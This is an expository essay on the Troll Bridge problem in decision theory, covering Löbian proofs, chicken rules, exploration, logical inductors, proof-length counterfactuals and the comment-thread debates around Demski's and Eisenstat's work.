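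A commenter noticed that the proof depends on the agent's default action, because line 3 fails if the agent crosses when it finds no useful proofs. Demski replied that it would be worrying if the agent's good sense depended on such a detail, and that one can adapt the troll to also blow up the bridge when the agent crosses by default. He hadn't checked this variant closely, but the proof needs only one more case, in which the agent crosses by default and the bridge explodes.

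### An agent that could weigh the risk

An agent that uses probabilities doesn't need a proof that the bridge is safe. It could decide that PA is very probably consistent and take the chance. Demski's second agent has probabilities that respect logic, meaning that it gives probability zero to anything PA refutes. It follows these rules in order:

1. If its probability of crossing is 0, it crosses.
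2. If its probability of not crossing is 0, it doesn't cross.
3. Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and it doesn't cross if there is a tie.

The first two rules together form a chicken rule, which makes the agent take any option to which it assigns probability zero. If the agent crosses because of the first rule, the troll now blows up the bridge.

Suppose again that PA proves X, and that the agent crosses. If its probability of crossing were above zero, its expected payoff for crossing would be −10, because the agent is certain of whatever PA proves. That is less than 0, so under the third rule it wouldn't cross. It must therefore have crossed because of the first rule, so the bridge explodes. This shows that X follows from its own provability, so by Löb's theorem PA proves X. The agent becomes certain that crossing brings −10 and doesn't cross.

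The argument only needs the payoff from an explosion to be below 0, so it still works if −10 is replaced with −0.000001. But an agent that weighed the risk would then cross unless it was almost certain that the bridge would explode. If q is its probability that the bridge explodes when it crosses, crossing is worth 10(1 − q) − 0.000001q, which is above 0 unless q is greater than about 99.99999%.

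It also doesn't help if the agent thinks its logic is very unlikely to fail. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.0001 to the first rule firing. Since X rules out every other way of crossing, its probability of crossing is also 0.0001, and its probability of an explosion given that it crosses is 0.0001/0.0001, or 1. The result would be the same if it assigned a probability of 10⁻¹² instead.

The second agent's refusal is a clearer mistake than the proof-based agent's, because it is designed to weigh risks against gains and still turns down a payoff of 10 to avoid a loss of a millionth. The proof-based agent had no way to weigh a small risk against a large gain, so one can defend its refusal even while disliking its reasons.

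### Four rules from the chicken rule to exploration

Demski argues that random exploration has the same weakness because it is a close relative of the chicken rule. He connects them through four rules, each similar to the next:

- **Proof:** if you prove that you won't take an option, take it.
- **Probability zero:** if your probability of taking an option is 0, take it.
- **Threshold:** if your probability of taking an option is below ε, take it.
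- **Random:** take an option at random with probability ε.

The proof rule and the probability-zero rule are nearly the same. They apply in the same cases if the agent gives probability zero to everything PA refutes and a positive probability to everything else. If the agent also gives probability zero to an option that PA doesn't refute, only the probability-zero rule applies to that option.

Replacing probability zero with a threshold is a bigger change. Demski justifies it by noting that an agent has little experience of actions it rarely takes, so its conditional estimates for them are also poor, even if well defined. But with a sound logic, a probability-zero rule of the first kind never fires, while a threshold rule fires repeatedly.

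The original troll checks only whether PA is inconsistent. An agent that follows the threshold rule or the random rule sometimes crosses for no good reason, and because PA is consistent, it gets 10. X is false on those rounds, so a sound PA can't prove it. Actual exploration therefore defeats the original troll, much as it defeated Fallenstein's variant of the 5-and-10 problem, and Demski's argument against exploration requires a different troll.

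The threshold and random rules differ mainly in whether the randomness comes from the agent's own probabilities or from an outside source. Demski considers the rules very similar. That seems right for a single agent, but not for copies that need to explore together.

All four rules can make the agent cross for a reason other than expecting a good outcome. A troll that can recognize such crossings can punish any of them. This supports Demski's main point, even though the rules range from never firing to firing often.

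### A troll that punishes exploration

Random exploration isn't a good reason to cross, so Demski's next troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring, or if PA is inconsistent. The agent plays many rounds and learns from them. With a small probability it explores, and a coin flip decides whether it crosses. Otherwise it follows the same rules as before, but breaks ties at random.

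Suppose PA proves that crossing in some round brings −10, and the agent crosses in that round. It knew that crossing was worth −10 and staying was worth 0, so its estimates weren't why it crossed. It crossed either because it was exploring or because its probability of crossing was 0. (If PA is inconsistent, it refutes everything, so that probability is also 0.) The bridge explodes in both cases, and Löb's theorem again gives a proof that crossing brings −10.

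This belief greatly reduces the agent's payoff. With ε = 0.01, an agent that otherwise crosses will cross because of exploration once in 200 rounds on average, and about 99.5% of its crossings succeed. It earns an average of 0.99 × 10 − 0.005 × 10 = 9.85 per round, while an agent that otherwise stays off the bridge loses an average of 0.05. Experience won't correct the second agent, because it crosses only when it explores, and the bridge explodes every time.

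Demski claims that an exploring agent built on a logical inductor also fails, in a way he calls "even more frustrating". It might cross successfully for a long time, apparently learning that crossing is safe, then find the Löbian proof and stop crossing. He omits the proof of this claim because it is more complicated.

*passing troll bridge* finds that an earlier form of the claim depends on how the market works. In that version, the agent gets 1 for crossing, 0.5 for staying, and 0 for an explosion. If the market assigns a statement 100% probability as soon as the deductive process proves it, the agent probably ends up refusing to cross.

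The standard logical inductor also appears able to fail, because it limits a trader's bets according to how much the trader could still lose, given what the deductive process has proved. A bet on a proved statement can't lose, so its size is unlimited. If a proof appears that crossing is bad, even a trader with little money can buy enough shares in that statement to outweigh every trader who bets on crossing. A proof that crossing is bad therefore keeps the agent off the bridge, which is the step that a Löbian argument needs.

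The loophole affects the 5-and-10 problem, where a rich trader might bet that wolves will maul the agent if it takes the $10. If a proof appeared that taking the $10 pays $10, a poor trader could outweigh the rich one with a single huge bet. According to *passing troll bridge*, this invalidates an argument that different logical inductors can settle on different bills. The post suggests that any given inductor could instead settle on either bill, depending on the order in which the proofs arrive.

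The post also describes a market in which the agent seems to cross. A new rule uses a trader's budget to limit how many shares it can buy or sell at once, even if the bet is safe. Under this rule, a proof that crossing is bad no longer guarantees that the agent believes it, so the Löbian argument fails.

One trader, the enforcer, has a large starting budget and bets that crossing will succeed. It begins buying when the price falls below 51 cents and is ready to spend its whole budget by the time the price reaches 50.5 cents. As long as its money lasts, crossing looks better than staying, which is worth 0.5. To push the price down, other traders have to sell shares to the enforcer for at most 51 cents each, and those shares nearly always turn out to be worth a dollar.

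To argue that the other traders won't get lucky and ruin the enforcer, the post relies on an unproved conjecture that a gambler who is losing on average almost never catches up with a much richer opponent. It also assumes that news of successful crossings arrives no later, on the whole, than news of explosions. The modified market isn't strictly a logical inductor, because some traders can exploit it, but the post says it keeps all the good properties proved in the original paper. The post calls its solution "horribly hacky" and predicts that a proper one won't need exploration steps.

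So agents of this kind may not all stop crossing. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski accepts that a looser connection to logic can block the proof, but finds this solution unprincipled. Tightening the connection improves the agent's beliefs by the usual standards, and it is strange if that makes its decisions much worse.

### Why an ordinary reinforcement learner is different

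A typical reinforcement learner estimates the reward of each action and explores at random. It doesn't reason about proofs, so it doesn't need a chicken rule. But the troll can still punish it for exploring, which can prevent it from learning to cross.

The outcome depends on the learner's starting estimates. If it starts with 5 for crossing and 0 for staying, it crosses by choice, gets 10, and keeps crossing. If it starts with −1 for crossing, it crosses only when it explores, and each explosion confirms its low estimate. The Löbian agents refuse to cross regardless of their initial beliefs.

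A harsher troll could blow up the bridge unless the agent has a record of successful crossings. Every learner would then fail, because none could get a first success. But these learners aren't making a mistake. Demski compares avoiding the bridge to keeping your hand out of a fire that burns you every time.

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* turns this contrast into two tests for whether a problem is a real Troll Bridge. The agent must fail whatever its starting beliefs, and it must still seem that the agent could simply cross safely. The gentler troll fails the first test when the agent is a reinforcement learner, and the harsher troll fails the second.

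In the comments on that post, Demski suggests that a very capable reinforcement learner would probably come to use logical reasoning internally. It might then handle Troll Bridge well by discarding the ways of thinking that failed there. That would solve the problem in practice without showing what the correct reasoning is. He also sees no obvious way to construct an interesting Troll Bridge for infra-Bayesian agents, because they don't have to be certain of what is provable.

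### Is the agent's reasoning wrong?

Some readers thought the first agent was reasoning sensibly. According to one, the agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that it is consistent. Only an inconsistent reasoner can prove its own consistency, so the bridge would blow up. Another reader thought the agent was right about what kind of agent it is, since someone who knew its code and saw it start to cross should expect an explosion.

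Demski replied with an example from chess. A player sees that moving the queen into danger forces checkmate in four moves. The player then thinks, "Only poor players put their queen in danger, and a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so I had better not." To judge a move, one has to work out its consequences without first assuming that only a poor player would make it.

The commenter pointed out that such reasoning can be sound. A player whose skill varies from day to day might reasonably treat an odd-looking move as a sign that they're playing badly and should avoid complicated positions. Demski conceded this and narrowed his objection to circular cases, in which a move looks foolish only because the player expects to play badly after making it. He also conceded that the proof-based agent might be more like the sensible player than the circular one, since it has a separate reason not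 to cross, namely that it can't prove crossing is safe.

The agent that uses probabilities has no such excuse, and Demski thinks that its reasoning "seems completely wrong". He seems to be right, because before the agent found the proof, it had no particular reason to think that it would cross only through a failure of its logic. A third commenter suggested that the agent's conditionals are right for someone predicting it from outside but wrong for the agent while it is deciding. Demski agreed and said that this was the problem he was pointing at.

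The same distinction explains why Demski compares Troll Bridge to the Smoking Lesion, a standard problem for evidential decision theory. Smoking is harmless in that problem, but a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. An evidential agent doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. In Troll Bridge, crossing would likewise be evidence that the agent's logic has failed. Demski thinks a proof-based agent is close to an evidential one, since both add an action to what they know and see what follows, as if they had observed the action. He has defended evidential decision theory against the chess example and others like it, but says these defences don't work against Troll Bridge.

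It is harder to say whether the problem is fair. Supporters of proof-based decision theory have told Demski that an agent can sensibly regard PA's consistency as something it controls, so the troll is punishing good reasoning. He agrees that the case against their theory depends almost entirely on this point. He also rejects some trolls as unfair, such as one that punishes anyone who crosses despite a proof that crossing is bad, because that rule presupposes that proofs are the right way to evaluate actions. The troll should count a reason for crossing as "dumb" only if supporters of the theory being tested would call it dumb too.

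The original troll comes close to meeting Slepnev's standard of fairness, because it looks only at the action and at a fact of arithmetic. The troll in the probabilistic version also checks which rule made the agent cross. This extra check is unnecessary if the agent gives probability zero exactly to what PA refutes, because the agent's first rule then fires only if PA is inconsistent, for the same reason as in line 5 of the first proof. The check is necessary against the exploring agent, because a troll that checks only arithmetic lets it cross safely while exploring. Troll Bridge is therefore a stronger objection to the chicken rule than to random exploration.

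Other readers doubted that the proof applies to an agent with limited time. Sauer argued that an agent confident but not certain of its consistency would cross because the expected payoff is positive, and that crossing for this reason doesn't reveal any inconsistency. Demski replied that a proof still holds for an uncertain agent. Once the agent sees the proof, it becomes certain, and the argument works again.

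A related objection is that an agent might cross because it hasn't found the proof. One could read "provable" as "provable within the agent's search", but such a search can find only finitely many theorems, and Löb's theorem is about systems at least as strong as PA. Demski answered that the bounded version of the theorem covers this case, but with extra assumptions, because a limited search may not find the right proof. Limited agents can therefore still have the problem, though a particular one might avoid it.

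One commenter said that in the agent's place they would reason, "I'm generally pretty reasonable, so I think I'll do fine", and stop there. But the Löbian proof is short, so to avoid finding it the agent would have to stop thinking early, when its other estimates are still poor. The same trade-off makes it hard to choose the early market in policy selection. The commenter also proposed letting the agent erase a harmful line of thought. Demski replied that if the agent returned to exactly its earlier state, it would have the same thought again, and if it returned to a different state, it might infer from the difference what it had erased.

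### Counterfactuals defined by proof length

Eisenstat originally devised the example to refute a conjecture about proof length. Garrabrant had discussed the idea that if "A implies B" has a short proof, and "A implies not-B" has only a much longer one or none, then B would happen if A were true. Proof length would then separate serious conditionals from those proved only by refuting A and applying the principle of explosion, since such proofs are usually long.

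In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, Eisenstat's agent chooses between two actions. Action 2 pays 5. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves "if A = 1, then U = 10", and otherwise takes action 2. This is Troll Bridge without the story. PA proves "if A = 1, then U = 0", and the argument uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem in place of Löb's:

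1. Suppose A = 1 and U is not 0. Then PA is consistent, because otherwise the payoff would be 0.
2. The agent took action 1, so PA proves "if A = 1, then U = 10".
3. PA can also prove that this proof exists, so it proves A = 1, and therefore U = 10.
4. PA has now proved everything supposed in line 1. Since PA is consistent, it stays consistent if one adds that supposition as an axiom.
5. But this means that PA with the added axiom proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it is inconsistent, so PA refutes the supposition. If A = 1, then U = 0.

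PA doesn't prove the opposite, because in a model of PA where "PA is inconsistent" is true, the agent's search succeeds, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 0. So the conjecture implies that action 1 would bring 0, though most people would expect 10. It even implies that PA would be inconsistent if the agent took action 1.

Eisenstat calls the second line of this argument "causally backwards". The agent takes action 1 because the search succeeds, but the argument infers the search's success from the action. Causal decision theory's surgery would block this inference, but nobody has a good equivalent for logic.

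The example also works if the agent checks only proofs of up to n characters. The proof that action 1 yields 0 stays short, growing only with the number of digits in n. PA can now also prove that action 1 yields 10, by running the agent, showing that it takes action 2, and applying the principle of explosion, but that proof must have more than n characters. The wrong payoff, 0, therefore has a much shorter proof than 10. If n is a million, the short proof has to mention a seven-digit number, while the long one is over a million characters long.

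*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed a new version of the conjecture based on a "distance" between statements, but an update reports that Eisenstat found a counterexample to that version too. *Counterfactual Induction* later built a variant of logical induction around proof length, which gives definite answers about impossible situations. This required replacing ordinary probabilities with a more general kind of valuation.

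King's 2023 computable agent also relies on proof length, since it accepts the first payoff it finds for each option. In the 5-and-10 problem, its clause about refuted options stopped the simplest self-fulfilling proof, because PA had no short way to rule out the clause firing and bringing the agent $10.

A troll can take this protection away. Suppose it blows up the bridge if the agent crosses even though PA has a refutation of crossing with fewer than some large number of characters. A program can check this. Suppose also that X, the statement that crossing brings −10, has a proof well below that limit, and that the agent stores the correct payoff of 0 for staying. If the agent crosses anyway, there are two possibilities:

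- **It found a refutation of crossing.** The clause then made it cross, and the bridge explodes.
- **It stored a different payoff for crossing.** The proof of that payoff and the proof of X together refute crossing, so the bridge explodes.

X is true either way, and PA can show this without listing all the proofs the agent examined. Therefore, if the limits are large enough for Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem, X should have a fairly short proof. The agent finds this proof, stores −10 and stays off the bridge.

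A longer search for refutations, which helped in the 5-and-10 problem, doesn't help here. To prove that crossing yields 10, PA must trace the agent's whole run, and that proof is always longer than the search. King's guarantee still holds, since PA has no short refutation of crossing, but it doesn't make the agent cross.

### Crossing despite a proof

Demski describes the result as a catch-22. An agent without a chicken rule can reject good options because of spurious proofs, but adding the rule can make it fall for the proof in Troll Bridge. He doesn't recommend dropping the rule, because spurious proofs come up much more often than trolls. One could accept that Troll Bridge is too hard, or look for a different account of what would happen if the agent took each option.

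*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* tries the second course, building on an idea of Eisenstat's. An agent's subjective probabilities need only satisfy a few coherence rules, and perhaps its counterfactuals can be subjective in the same way. The main rule would be that the counterfactual for an action the agent takes must match what happens. There is no chicken rule or forced exploration. The agent takes the action with the best counterfactual payoff, and it experiments only when it expects the information to be worth the payoff it gives up.

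Suppose such an agent has a counterfactual payoff of 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. If PA proved X, the statement that crossing brings −10, the agent would still cross, because the proof doesn't change its counterfactual payoffs. It would be crossing for a good reason, so the bridge would hold and it would get 10. "If X is provable, then X" therefore no longer follows, and Löb's theorem can't be used to prove X. Since no proof of X appears, the agent's ordinary conditional estimate for crossing can also be 10.

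The troll could instead punish agents whose counterfactuals differ from their conditional estimates. Demski thinks this would make the problem uninteresting. The troll would punish everyone who doesn't follow evidential decision theory, and evidential agents don't cross, so nobody could get the payoff of 10.

The freedom that lets this agent cross can also keep it from learning. Demski considers a repeated Newcomb's problem in which one box holds $1 and the other holds $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box. The agent takes only the second box and gets $10. It may conclude that taking both would have brought $11, and since it never sees what happens when it takes both, it may believe this forever. Demski separately argues that an agent whose counterfactuals differ from its conditional estimates will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. So he wants rules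 that make counterfactuals and conditional estimates converge as the agent gains experience, but don't force them to agree whenever PA proves something. He suggests some ways to do this but hasn't constructed a working version.

A commenter argued that if the agent takes its counterfactuals from a system other than PA, the troll could instead blow up the bridge when that system is inconsistent. The Löbian proof would then work inside the new system, provided it draws inferences much as PA does. Demski agreed that this was a serious concern. He proposed making the system so weak, with very few rules about what follows from what, that the proof fails. He also admitted that an agent with the wrong initial beliefs could still refuse to cross, and that his proposal only makes crossing *permissible* for a rational agent.
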